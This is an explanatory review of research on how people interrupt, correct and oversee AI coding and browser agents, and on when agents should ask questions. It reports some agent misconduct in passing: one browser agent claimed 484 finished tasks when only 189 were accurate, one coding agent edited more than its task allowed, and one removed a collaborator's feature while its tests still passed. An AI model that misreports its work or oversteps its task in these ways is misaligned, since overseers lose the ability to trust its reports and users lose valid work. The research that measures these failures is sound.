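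Claude sorted the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. The most common reason, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17 percent, the agent was slow, had hung or was doing too much. In 7 percent, people stopped it because they already had enough help, and in another 7 percent because they wanted to do the next step themselves. In 5 percent, they changed the requirements.

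*SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, includes an example of a correction. A user asked the agent to update a README, the file that introduces a software project, but the agent began running installation commands. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word. As with the shoes under $100, the original request had contained everything the agent needed.

The toothpaste problem has a counterpart in coding. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 11,579 sessions in which developers rarely specified a task fully at the start and instead refined it as they went. A correction halfway through may therefore be part of working out the request, not a sign that the developer or the agent failed.

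### Better oversight, or less of it?

Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how users supervise the agent as they gain experience. New users check each action beforehand and can refuse a bad one, so they have little reason to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The company sees the rise in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, and argues that oversight depends on being able to intervene when it matters and doesn't require approving every action.

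This is plausible, and people may not lose much by giving up the approvals. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, which the company takes as a sign that the review can become habitual. A prompt that someone approves without reading provides very little protection. The February figures also predate the new default. People on the plans it covers no longer start out approving each action by hand, so the same study today might find a different curve.

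But the rise in interruptions could have other explanations. Users who have switched off approvals can stop a bad action only by interrupting, so they would interrupt some actions they would otherwise have refused to approve. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. And the experienced users in the study are unusually heavy users. It covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day. People who found the agent hard to supervise may have stopped using it long before reaching 750 sessions.

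A higher rate of interruption isn't good in itself, because users may interrupt less when they have stopped watching or when the agent makes fewer mistakes. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark that replays real coding sessions with a simulated user, likewise found that agents that performed better needed far less correction.

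Telling these apart requires knowing how many mistakes the agent made and what share of them users stopped in time. Neither CowCorpus nor Anthropic's study measures that. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, only about 3 turns in 100 involve a correction or missing context (32 percent of 9 percent). That rate would suggest close supervision if the agent went wrong in 4 turns out of 100, but poor supervision if it went wrong in 20.

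In the study's data on other companies' agents, people were involved in 87 percent of the actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Some decline is unavoidable, since approving every step becomes impractical as tasks grow, but it gives some reason for caution because mistakes are probably harder to spot in complex tasks.

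The experienced users' approach is probably sensible for programming. They give up many checks that they were hardly using, but they can still stop the agent. The evidence doesn't show that they catch more of its mistakes.

### From coding to browsing

Anthropic warns that these patterns may not hold outside programming. Software is unusually easy to supervise because a developer can run the code, compare versions and review the result before releasing it. Interrupting a coding agent late usually means some wasted work, whereas a browser agent may already have placed an order.

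A developer also gets better signals that something is wrong. A failed test or an error message attracts attention without constant watching, whereas nothing flags the wrong aquarium price.

*Calm Agent* (2026) proposes a design for people who are mostly busy with something else while an agent works. They can check on a task, change its goal or take direct control at any time, and the agent calls on them when it needs to. This seems close to how many people would use a browser agent at home. The design makes checking easier, but users still have to do it at the right moment.

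Some learning probably carries over. The CowCorpus participants who took over early, on tasks that had already gone wrong once, behaved on a small scale like the experienced users Anthropic describes. Someone who orders groceries through an agent every week could soon learn that it picks bad substitutes and watch that step. A family that prices an aquarium pass perhaps once a year has less chance to learn, and the site may have changed by the next time.

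## Can an agent change course after an interruption?

Pausing an agent takes one click, but the agent then has the harder task of working out how much of its earlier work is still valid.

Suppose the aquarium family decides to buy day tickets. The agent has picked a Tuesday, entered two adults and a five-year-old, and put the tickets in the basket. Then a parent pauses the agent and types, "Make it Saturday. And we live in Washington."

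The agent first has to make sure that a click it had already chosen doesn't go through after the pause. *Serving a Revisable World* (2026) describes a similar requirement for the servers that run the models. They must discard output from the abandoned plan, but they can reuse earlier processing of material that both plans share. In the family's case, the party size is still right, but the date and any total the agent noted earlier are wrong. The resident box also needs a tick, and the Tuesday tickets have to come out of the basket. If the agent only returns to the calendar and adds Saturday tickets, the family may end up paying for both days.

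*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) shows how an agent can give a wrong answer when it leaves old information in a form. An agent was comparing walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University on a map site. It had filled in a starting point and clicked "Go" when the user asked it to start from Randyland, a Pittsburgh art museum, instead. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the "From" field and compared times for the wrong route. In the successful run, it edited the field, recalculated the route and then answered.

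### InterruptBench

The map task comes from InterruptBench, which Zou and colleagues built to measure how well web agents handle a new message mid-task. It uses 165 tasks from WebArena-Lite, a human-checked set that runs on test versions of five kinds of site: a forum, a code-hosting service, a shop, a shop's management system and a map. A program checks whether the agent succeeded.

Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote each request in three ways and wrote a follow-up message for each:

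- Addition: the request leaves out a detail, and the message supplies it.
- Revision: the request contains a mistake, and the message corrects it.
- Retraction: the request includes an extra condition, and the message withdraws it.

The request and the message together always mean the same as the original task, so the original checks still apply. The researchers also reviewed every message by hand to confirm that the agent needed it.

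In each test, the agent first works through the rewritten request to the end. The researchers then replay that run up to a set point, by default 60 percent of the way through, insert the message and let the agent continue. An agent that took 20 actions the first time would get the message after action 12. The main measure is success within a given number of further actions:

SR(k) = (1/N) × Σ 1[τ_i ≤ k]

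Here N is the number of tasks, τ_i is the number of actions the agent takes to complete task i after the message, and 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

With additions, Opus 4.5 reached about 50 percent within 10 actions and 55 percent within 30. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from roughly 40 to 44 percent over the same range, and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 33 to 38 percent. Most recoveries happened within the first 10 actions.

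The table gives each model's final success rate with the message, followed by its rate without the message in brackets. The percentages follow from the paper's counts of paired runs. (Two appendix captions reverse the labels for those pairs, but only this reading matches the paper's curves.)

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% (13%) | 54% (2%) | 52% (30%) |
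| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% (13%) | 41% (4%) | 39% (26%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% (8%) | 37% (5%) | 38% (18%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% (12%) | 26% (2%) | 30% (16%) |
| Qwen3 | 27% (8%) | 26% (1%) | 28% (20%) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22% (8%) | 18% (2%) | 19% (13%) |

### What the baseline shows

In the table, the uninterrupted agent has only the faulty request, and the checker marks it against a goal that nobody gave it. The comparison therefore measures whether an agent uses the message, not whether interruptions help. Measuring the harm of being interrupted would require a third run with the full request from the start. Without that run, it's unclear how many of Opus's failures came from the late message and how many from tasks it couldn't do anyway.

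The baseline is highest for retractions, probably because a result that meets the original request often meets the looser one too. If a user asks for a red kettle under $40 and then drops the colour, a red kettle under $40 is still acceptable.

The closest thing to evidence of harm is the tasks that an agent completed without the message but failed with it. Across the six models, there were 20 such cases out of 105 for additions and 45 out of 203 for retractions. Some of these failures may be due to chance, since an agent that continues twice from the same point may act differently each time.

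Zou and colleagues also counted output tokens, the small pieces of text that a model generates. An addition raised the average per task by 138 tokens for Opus (8 percent), 671 for Sonnet (22 percent) and 1,699 for Haiku (44 percent). The average number of actions changed by less than one for every model, so the increase came mostly from writing more at each step. Much of the extra text did not improve the result. On tasks that Haiku failed both with and without the message, the message added 2,624 tokens on average.

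Revisions reduced Opus's token use by 785 tokens, and retractions reduced it by 1,061. These reductions also depend on the baseline, because an agent that doesn't receive the correction may keep searching for something that doesn't exist.

### Several messages, and earlier or later ones

A separate test starts with a request that needs three changes and sends the agent none, one, two or three of them, each in its own message. Opus completed 5 percent of tasks with no messages, 21 percent with one, 36 percent with two and 42 percent with three. With all three messages, Sonnet's completion rate rose from 4 to 41 percent and Mistral's only from 3 to 14 percent. Most of the increase is expected because an agent that has received only one of the three messages still has the wrong request.

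Opus's final success rate was 42 percent after three messages and 55 percent after a single addition, on the same underlying tasks. Assembling a request from several corrections seems to be harder, though the agent also started further from the goal in those cases. Zou and colleagues suggest that later messages can interfere with earlier ones, citing DeepSeek's fall from 21.2 to 20.6 percent between the second and third messages, but that is a difference of one task in 165.

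They also moved the interruption to 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent of the original run, and concluded that large models succeed more often when the message comes later, while smaller models succeed less often. Opus fits this pattern, with 47 percent success after the earliest message and 57 percent after the latest, but Sonnet fell from 47 to 42 percent. Haiku's results for the last three positions are identical to DeepSeek's on every site, and its 28 percent at the default position conflicts with the 38 percent in the main results. Haiku's figures look like a copying error, so the effect of timing is still unclear.

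All six models date from 2025, and their successors may do much better. The messages are synthetic, and each one is relevant and clear, whereas a real user might type "no, the other one". InterruptBench also doesn't test takeovers, because no user touches the browser.

### Newer models in a changing workspace

*SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring harm, although it studies programming. It saves a coding agent's state partway through a task and continues from it twice, once as before and once after a relevant change, such as to the code, a tool or the instructions. The unchanged continuation has everything it needs for its own goal, so it is a fairer baseline than InterruptBench's.

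All 17 systems did worse after a change. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 67 percent of unchanged continuations and 25 percent of changed ones, and Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 62 to 18 percent. Of the cases where Astra succeeded without a change, it also succeeded with one in only 30 percent.

Some of this drop comes from stricter marking. After a change, the agent may also have to preserve other people's valid work and show that it rechecked the current state. No system scored above zero in the scenarios about outdated evidence. In one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol passed the original tests but failed because it hadn't rechecked its source after its last edits and had edited more than the task allowed.

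However, the requirement to preserve valid work catches a real problem. In a task on Django, a toolkit for building websites, a collaborator added a feature while Sol was working. Sol used the feature, then removed it while fixing the original bug, and all 39 original tests still passed. A browser agent could similarly untick the parent's box and still produce a plausible total.

Huang and colleagues tried to help five of the systems, none among the three strongest. They first announced the change, then added a fresh view of the current state, and finally removed the conversation from before the change. Together these steps raised the success rate by 6 to 9 percentage points, but it stayed below 18 percent. Success meant succeeding in both continuations or finishing before the change. In four of the five systems, removing the old conversation helped most.

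This suggests that old assumptions in a long history can outweigh a correction at the end. A browser agent might do better to restart from a short summary of the revised request and the current page. But the summary would have to include everything the parent had said that still applied, or they would have to repeat instructions.

### Noticing that the page has changed

An agent can also act on an outdated view of the screen when nobody has interrupted it. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) attributes 26.3 percent of the failures it examined to screen information that was invented, out of date or not tied to the element the agent was about to use.

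Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, tested what an agent should do when the screen changes while its model is still thinking. In one task, the agent had to click a drifting balloon. It could carry out its original click, restart the model with a new screenshot, or keep the planned click and update only its position. These are the results for Qwen3.8-27B, in successes out of 100:

| What changed | Original action | Restart the model | Update the action |
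|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon drifts at 2 pixels a second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon drifts at 4 pixels a second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon jumps once, then stays still | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Login code changes once | 0 | 98 | 100 |

Restarting failed on the drifting balloon because the balloon kept moving during the extra thinking time. Restarting worked when the screen changed once and then stayed the same. Most user interruptions are probably like the second case, since a box that a parent ticks stays ticked, so an agent usually has time to take a new screenshot and think again.

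An agent may also need to make a new decision after an interruption. Updating the position of a click is enough only if the click is still the right action. In Chen and Wang's trading task, a signal reversed and the agent had to decide again. It would also have to do so if a parent switched from day tickets to a membership.

Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, add a second, much smaller model that monitors the screen continuously. Their system, NightWatch, can cancel the main model's reasoning when a dialog, an error or a different page appears. It can also block a click whose target has moved and end a wait as soon as the page is ready. On 100 desktop tasks with MiMo-V2.6-Flash as the main model, NightWatch cut the share of steps with an outdated action from 17.4 to 8.3 percent. Task success barely changed, at 68.0 percent with NightWatch and 66.3 percent without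 it.

On 49 tasks with changing web pages, the success rate rose from 39.5 to 44.2 percent with MiMo but stayed at 34.7 percent with Qwen3.8-27B. Results varied by four or five points between runs, so there is stronger evidence that outdated clicks fell than that success improved. NightWatch also might not react when a parent ticks the resident box, because that change isn't a dialog, an error or a new page.

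### Recognising the user's changes

*OpenGCUA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent on a shared computer shouldn't assume it caused every change. Otherwise, it may undo a user's correction, mistaking it for its own error.

In *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) saw this kind of conflict when 10 professional designers worked alongside an agent in Figma, a design program. The agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, tracked changes to the canvas but not who had made them, and it sometimes reversed or misread the designers' edits. Designers who had seen this happen avoided stepping in again while the agent was working, and instead described their ideas in the interview afterwards.

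A user who learns that corrections don't last has little reason to keep watching for errors, which may harm oversight more than the lost edit.

Son and colleagues' second version, CLEO, keeps separate summaries of what the user and the agent did. It revises its plan only when the user's changes conflict with the plan or point in a new direction. Twelve other designers used it and worked on the canvas alongside the agent in about 34 percent of 255 turns. The two studies used different tasks and participants, so they don't show how much of the change in behaviour came from the new design.

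CowPilot's log of the user's clicks provides some of the same information in a browser. A good test would have a user change a field during a takeover, then check whether the agent kept the change and drew the right conclusion from it. In *SWE-Touch* (2026), a similar benchmark for programming, a simulated user makes up to three attempts to edit the code that the agent is reading or changing, and sends a message with each attempt.

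### Going back to an earlier step

Sometimes the simplest response to an interruption is to return to the point before the mistake. Software can do this reliably with files. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the agent's conversation and working files at every decision. The agent can then restore an earlier point and continue with a short summary of what it learned from the failed attempt.

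On 82 engineering tasks, going back to an earlier state with AgentRewind led to more successes than continuing from the current state or restarting, with both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. The agent chose when to go back, after automatic feedback on its work, so the tests don't cover users changing their minds. AgentRewind also can't undo network requests or actions on outside services, which include a browser agent's most important actions.

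*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for an agent to return to an earlier page on a website. The method distinguishes temporary changes, such as an open menu or a ticked box, from lasting ones, such as a submitted form. To go back, the agent opens the nearest saved address in a second tab and repeats the remaining steps there. Before each step, it compares the page with a saved copy. If they don't match, it abandons the attempt and leaves the original tab unchanged.

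Once the agent makes a lasting change, WebOperator discards all earlier pages as return points. It identifies such changes partly from the browser's network traffic, because requests that fetch a page usually differ in type from those that submit data. This rule will sometimes be wrong. For example, if a site sends an ordinary search as a submission, the agent loses return points it could have kept.

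Even when an agent can't go back, it may be able to repair the result. Putting Tuesday's tickets in the basket may count as a lasting change, but the agent can still remove them. A payment is harder to reverse. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 included any way to undo something, whether by correcting a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished task or reversing an outside effect such as a payment. Ways to reverse outside effects were even rarer.

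If the agent is paused during checkout, the payment may go through before it sees the confirmation. *Work Agents* (2026) advises that a resuming agent should check what an outside action did before retrying it or attempting a repair. In the family's case, the agent should look for an order confirmation before pressing "Pay" again. If the Tuesday order went through, the agent can't switch to Saturday just by editing the form and has to find out whether the aquarium will exchange the tickets.

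## When is a question worth the interruption?

An agent should ask a question when the expected loss that an answer would prevent is greater than the cost of asking.

Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the agent has misread a request, and a question would take the user 3 minutes to answer. If a misreading would take 20 minutes to repair, the expected loss from not asking is 0.3 × 20 = 6 minutes, so the agent should ask. If the repair would take 2 minutes, the expected loss is only 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 minutes, so the agent should carry on without asking.

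In general, the agent should ask if

p × L > c

where p is the chance of a misreading, L is what a misreading would cost, and c is the cost of the question. Dividing by L gives the level of doubt at which a question starts to pay, c/L. That is 15 percent in the first case. In the second it is 150 percent, so no amount of doubt would justify asking. An agent that asks whenever its confidence drops below one fixed level will get one of these two cases wrong.

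### Where the rule comes from

Horvitz worked out a version of this for LookOut, the 1990s email assistant. Each of its options has one value if the user wants an appointment and another if they don't. These scores are invented, on Horvitz's scale from 0 to 1:

| Option | User wants an appointment | User doesn't want one |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 1 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Open the calendar | 1 | 0 |

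If the user wants an appointment with probability p, doing nothing scores 1 − p on average, asking scores 0.8, and opening the calendar scores p. LookOut should therefore do nothing when p is below 20 percent, ask when it is between 20 and 80 percent, and act when it is above 80 percent. If the user is busy and the score for asking falls to 0.6, LookOut should ask only between 40 and 60 percent.

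A browser agent usually has a job already and has to choose between several readings of it. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply a standard idea from decision theory to this choice. Let V(b) be the expected value of the agent's best action, given its current beliefs b about what the user wants. The value of a question q is then

VoI(q) = Σ P(y) × V(b_y) − V(b)

where y is a possible answer, P(y) is its probability, and b_y is what the agent would believe after hearing it. The agent asks the question with the highest value after subtracting c, provided that the result is above zero. With two possible readings, equally costly mistakes and a reliable answer, VoI is simply p × L.

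Under the formula, a question is worth nothing if no possible answer would change what the agent does next, so uncertainty alone isn't a reason to ask.

### When the answer may be wrong

People misunderstand questions and misremember facts. If the user's answer is wrong with probability e, and the agent follows it, the agent still makes a mistake with probability e. The question pays only if

(p − e) × L > c

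In the 20-minute case, the question is still worthwhile if the user's answer is wrong 10 percent of the time, because it saves an average of 0.2 × 20 = 4 minutes. At 15 percent, the time saved equals the time the interruption takes. If the user is as likely to be wrong as the agent, the question saves no time. *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on agents that remember their users' preferences, derives a similar condition for an agent that always asks, but gives no evidence about how accurate real answers are.

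Better wording can lower e without adding to the interruption. The aquarium requires both adults to prove that they live in Washington, but a parent might correctly say that the family lives there when only one adult can prove it. Asking "Can both adults show proof of living in Washington?" would be safer.

### What a mistake would cost

L depends on how easily someone can undo the mistake. While the agent is only collecting aquarium prices, it can look them up again in a minute or two. When it is about to buy tickets that the aquarium won't refund on request, the same doubt about residency matters much more. While its steps are reversible, the agent can sometimes put off a question in case a later page answers it. It should ask before a step it can't undo, even if the user also has to approve that step.

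L also depends on whether the user notices a mistake. Suppose one takes 2 minutes to repair if they notice it but does harm equivalent to 40 lost minutes if they don't. If they notice half of such mistakes, L is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 40 = 21 minutes, and the 3-minute question is worth asking after all.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a method that compares asking now with acting first and letting the user correct the result. In tests on ambiguous factual questions, where a simulated user accepted or corrected each answer, REVOIR often estimated that asking first had no advantage.

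Real users may not know that there is anything to correct. In *Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025), four blind or low-vision people used a browser agent for a week. Later interviews covered cases where the agent had made a choice without asking, and 95 percent of the time participants hadn't realised that there were other valid options. The interviews covered only a few tasks per person, and sighted users might notice more, but only if they were watching.

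### How unsure the agent is

The agent also has to estimate how likely it is to be wrong. Dong and colleagues have a language model assign a probability to each possible meaning of the request. REVOIR has a model propose several meanings and score how well each fits the conversation. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues avoid the probabilities that a model assigns to text internally, because typos or length can change them.

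Both methods can weigh only the meanings on the list. If the model leaves out the possibility that the family lives in Washington, the calculated value of asking about it is zero. This seems to be the most serious limit on the decision rule, since unnoticed assumptions are the ones most worth asking about.

### What an interruption costs

A question takes up the user's time both while they answer it and while they get back to what they were doing. Bailey and Konstan (2006), in *On the need for attention-aware systems*, gave 50 people short computer tasks, such as adding numbers or filling in a form, and small extra tasks, such as choosing a title for a news summary. Half the people got the extra tasks in the middle of a main task, and half got them between main tasks.

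Compared with people interrupted between tasks, those interrupted during a task took 3 to 27 percent longer, depending on the task, and made twice as many errors. They also reported 31 to 106 percent more annoyance. Both groups had the same work to do, so the timing of the interruption probably explains the difference. Each main task took only about 30 seconds, so waiting until the end of one meant only a short delay.

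At work, an interruption can take much more time. For *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, Iqbal and Horvitz (2007) logged the computer use of 27 Microsoft employees for two weeks. When an email or instant message drew people away, they took an average of 8 to 10 minutes to return to any program they had left, and another 11 to 17 minutes to resume what they had been doing. After 27 percent of alerts, they spent more than two hours away from the windows they had just been using. The alerts can't account for all of this time, because people also used the break to read other email, and the study had no comparison period without alerts.

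Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008), in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, found that interrupted people worked faster. Forty-eight people answered emails in a simulated office job, and in some rounds a supervisor interrupted them about every two minutes. Those rounds took a little over 20 minutes, excluding the interruptions, compared with almost 23 for uninterrupted ones. People made no more errors when interrupted, but they rated their stress above 9 on a 20-point scale, compared with 6.9 without interruptions. Questions related to their work saved no time compared with unrelated ones.

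These results are compatible because Bailey and Konstan compared two moments for an interruption, whereas Mark and colleagues compared working with interruptions to working without them. Mark and colleagues' participants could also speed up because they knew more interruptions were coming. But a rule based only on time would not account for the stress of being interrupted.

A question may take 3 minutes or less of a parent's time if they are watching the agent. If they are writing a report and need another 10 minutes to get back into it, c rises to 13 minutes, and the question is no longer worth asking, even for the mistake that takes 20 minutes to repair. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), a paper about brief waits while an agent works, likewise notes that unrequested help is generally a greater burden when the user is busier.

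LookOut delayed its offers of help according to the length of the email, because people wanted more time with longer messages before accepting. Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, tested timing with 15 professional programmers over five days, using an assistant that offered suggestions at several points. The programmers engaged with 52 percent of the suggestions that came at natural breaks, such as just after they had saved a finished piece of work to the project's history. They dismissed 62 percent of those that came mid-task, such as after they had rejected an AI edit.

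The study supports waiting for a break, but someone who has just rejected one AI edit may not want another suggestion, whatever the timing. A suggestion is also easier to ignore than a question that is holding up a task. A browser agent on a remote computer may also be unable to tell when its user reaches a break in other work.

### Before the task, during it, or all at once

An early answer prevents more wasted work than a late one. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed one piece of information from each request and supplied it at a set point in the run. They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of short tasks with real software tools. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded when the request left out either the goal (what to produce) or an input (which data to use).

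| When the agent got the information | Goal missing | Input missing |
|---|---|---|
| In the original request | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

Gulati and colleagues conclude that goal information loses nearly all its value after the first 10 percent of a run, while input information stays useful until about halfway. But the figures show little contrast, since by the 30 percent point both kinds had lost about three-quarters of the gain they gave at 10 percent. The difference is that goal information gave a larger gain at the start.

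The paper also states that any answer after the midpoint is worse than no answer. That fits the last input figure, though the groups were small. In the programming tasks, however, supplying a missing rule 90 percent of the way through still raised success from 56 to 68 percent.

But an early question can't cover choices that neither the agent nor the user has thought of yet, such as the resident box or the brand of toothpaste. It makes sense to settle the goal first and ask about particular options when they appear on screen.

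An agent can sometimes keep working while it waits for an answer. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model agents that can search for a missing fact, ask a person, or continue with other parts of the task. An agent with nothing else to do should often search first, since waiting would waste its time. If it has other work, asking straight away can be better, because the answer may arrive while the agent is busy. For example, the agent could ask about proof of residency and look up the membership price in the meantime.

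In one example, under the best policy, the person's chance of having to answer a question rises from 50 to 75 percent when there is one extra unit of other work. More questions can therefore be a sign of good planning. The agent can also withdraw a question if it finds the answer first.

When several agents share one person, the best order for answering depends on all the waiting questions. An urgent question may have to wait if its agent is likely to find the answer alone. In simulations, a policy by Wang and colleagues that accounts for this had average costs 18 to 31 percent lower than three common rules. They assume that every answer is correct and that the system can estimate each search's chance of success.

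The model also treats the burden of being notified separately from the burden of answering, which helps explain when to bundle questions. Suppose that, of the 3 minutes a question takes, the person spends 2 breaking off from other work and returning to it, and 1 answering. Six questions asked separately take 18 minutes, but six asked together take 8. Once the agent is going to interrupt anyway, each further question is worth asking if it saves more than 1 minute.

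When an agent bundles its questions, the user may answer some that a later page would have made unnecessary. They may also have to choose before seeing the options, or rush through a long list. Bundling seems best for facts the user already knows, such as travel dates and the number of visits.

### Morae

Morae is a browser agent that pauses when it finds a choice the user should make. Peng and colleagues designed it for blind and low-vision people, who can't easily glance at the page to see which options the agent passed over.

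In their field study, the earlier agent reported finishing 484 tasks but had completed only 189 accurately. It had failed 113 outright, and in the other 182 it had made a choice that the request left open. Of those 182 requests, 107 lacked details, such as a travel date, and 75 could be met equally well by several options.

One participant asked for the cheapest sparkling water on a shop's website, and the agent picked one of several at the same price without mentioning the other flavours or their ratings. Given a request like this, Morae works as follows at each step:

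1. It identifies the actions it must take before it can judge whether there is a real choice, and does those first. Here, it has to search for the water and sort the results by price.
2. It writes questions to itself about possible ambiguities, such as whether several products meet the request, and answers them from the page and its history. It can also decide that a question is unanswerable or unimportant and proceed.
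3. If it finds an ambiguity, it checks whether it has enough detail for the user to choose. If not, it gathers more, such as flavours and ratings.
4. With enough detail, it pauses and shows the options in a form that works with a screen reader. If it finds no ambiguity, it continues.

The form can cover several decisions. For an incomplete flight request, Morae lists the missing date, ticket type and travel class, along with any defaults it would otherwise use.

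Peng and colleagues tested the method on 256 tasks, half of which needed a pause. To succeed, an agent had to pause at exactly the right step, or finish without pausing if the task didn't need it. All the versions except OpenAI's Operator used GPT-4o.

| Method | Success when a pause was needed | Success when no pause was needed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to pause if unsure | 18.0% | 33.1% | 25.5% |
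| Ambiguity questions written at the start | 32.3% | 25.0% | 28.6% |
| New ambiguity questions at each step | 41.1% | 27.9% | 34.5% |
| Operator | 50.8% | 55.5% | 53.1% |
| Morae | 65.6% | 44.8% | 55.2% |

The first three rows suggest that telling an agent to ask when unsure is not enough, and that looking for ambiguities as the page changes helps. But the scoring favours this approach because it counts a pause before the chosen step as a mistake, even if an early question would have been just as useful to the user.

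Morae's success rate was 14.8 percentage points higher than Operator's on tasks that needed a pause and 10.7 points lower on the others. It would therefore have a higher overall success rate only if more than about 42 percent of tasks needed a pause. In the field study, the agent faced an open choice in 38 percent of the tasks it reported finishing, which would make the two systems' overall rates roughly equal. An unnecessary pause and an unwanted choice also count equally against the success rate, but users may not find them equally bad. Both systems date from 2025, and the balance may be different with newer models.

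Ten other blind or low-vision people then tried Morae, Operator and the earlier agent, TaxyAI, on a shop, a calendar and a document editor. On average, they completed 5.5 tasks with Morae and 3.9 with Operator, and made about four choices that matched their preferences with Morae, compared with three with Operator. Morae was slower, taking 129 seconds to Operator's 87. If those are times per task, nine tasks would take just over six minutes longer with Morae, and users would complete one or two more of them and make about one more choice that matched their preferences.

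All ten participants preferred Morae, but the pauses may not be the only reason. Morae also gave sound cues and worked with people's own screen readers, while Operator showed its browser as a stream of images that screen readers couldn't read. One participant was happy to let the agent continue alone and suggested letting users set how often it pauses.

### Building the decision into an agent

Dong et al. and Nguyen-Hien et al. apply the decision rule while the agent is running, without training the agent. The agent drafts possible questions, simulates the user's answers, and estimates how much each answer would improve its next action. This probably adds some delay, but a designer can change the penalty for asking a question without retraining a model.

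Dong and colleagues tested their version with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and a simulated shop. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty for asking a question. The researchers set the penalty themselves, so the results don't show that an agent can work out how busy a real user is.

On a household planning test, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of a simulated user's preferences. A model trained to ask questions using other researchers' method satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. Even an agent that always asked scored about 6 points lower than REVOIR. Ordinary reasoning models tended to ask less when they had more time to think, so extra reasoning doesn't seem to replace explicitly weighing whether a question is worth the interruption.

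Training can also teach a model to pause. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes training Claude in ambiguous situations and rewarding it for pausing instead of assuming. The company wants Claude to look up facts it can find and ask about preferences only the user can settle. A model trained only on ambiguous cases might learn to pause too often, so the training presumably also needs cases where it should continue.

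Anthropic reports that Claude checks in with users about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, and presents this as a sign of the training's effect. The evidence would be stronger with a comparison to a model that hadn't had the training. Even then, asking twice as often would be right only if complex tasks contained about twice as many decisions worth the user's time.

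## How well do current agents ask?

Current browser agents seldom ask about details that a request leaves out, and most of the questions they do ask are about something else. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured this with nine models and 74 tasks. The agent looks something up on live websites in 38 of the tasks, and in the other 36 it completes an action, such as ordering food or booking a stay, on a copy of a real site.

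GPT-5.6 Terra played the user. It received each task's full instruction and the profile of an invented person, such as a retiree on a modest income, and rewrote the request in that person's words. The agent saw only the rewritten request and could ask up to five questions, which the simulated user answered from the full instruction. Each task went to four different simulated users.

| Model | Asked, information tasks | Asked, action tasks | Questions | Share about something left out |
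|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.0% | 53.5% | 158 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.8% | 49.3% | 122 | 27% |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 40.3% | 96 | 21% |
| Kimi K3 | 4.6% | 22.9% | 55 | 36% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 3.3% | 27.1% | 64 | 23% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 3.3% | 16.7% | 31 | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.0% | 31.2% | 65 | 42% |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.3% | 2.8% | 9 | 33% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 6.4% | 9 | 33% |

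On information tasks, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked the user questions in more than 5 percent of runs. There was plenty to ask about, since about a quarter of the requirements in Astra's runs never came up in the conversation.

Astra's higher rate also had little to do with missing details. Even with the full instruction, which includes every requirement, Astra asked in 21.1 percent of information tasks, compared with 7.9 percent for Opus 5.5.

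The rates for action tasks look better, but many of those questions were approval requests. When the user wanted to review something first, agents asked a question in 78 percent of runs, mostly for confirmation. Agents asked in only 16 percent of runs when the user told them to act.

Of the 609 questions the nine models asked, 24 percent were about a requirement the user had left out, 53 percent about one the user had already stated, and 23 percent about no requirement. Asking about a stated requirement can be sensible, for instance to confirm a date before booking. Models that asked more questions didn't reliably uncover more missing requirements. Astra's 158 questions included about 24 on missing requirements, while DeepSeek's 65 included about 27.

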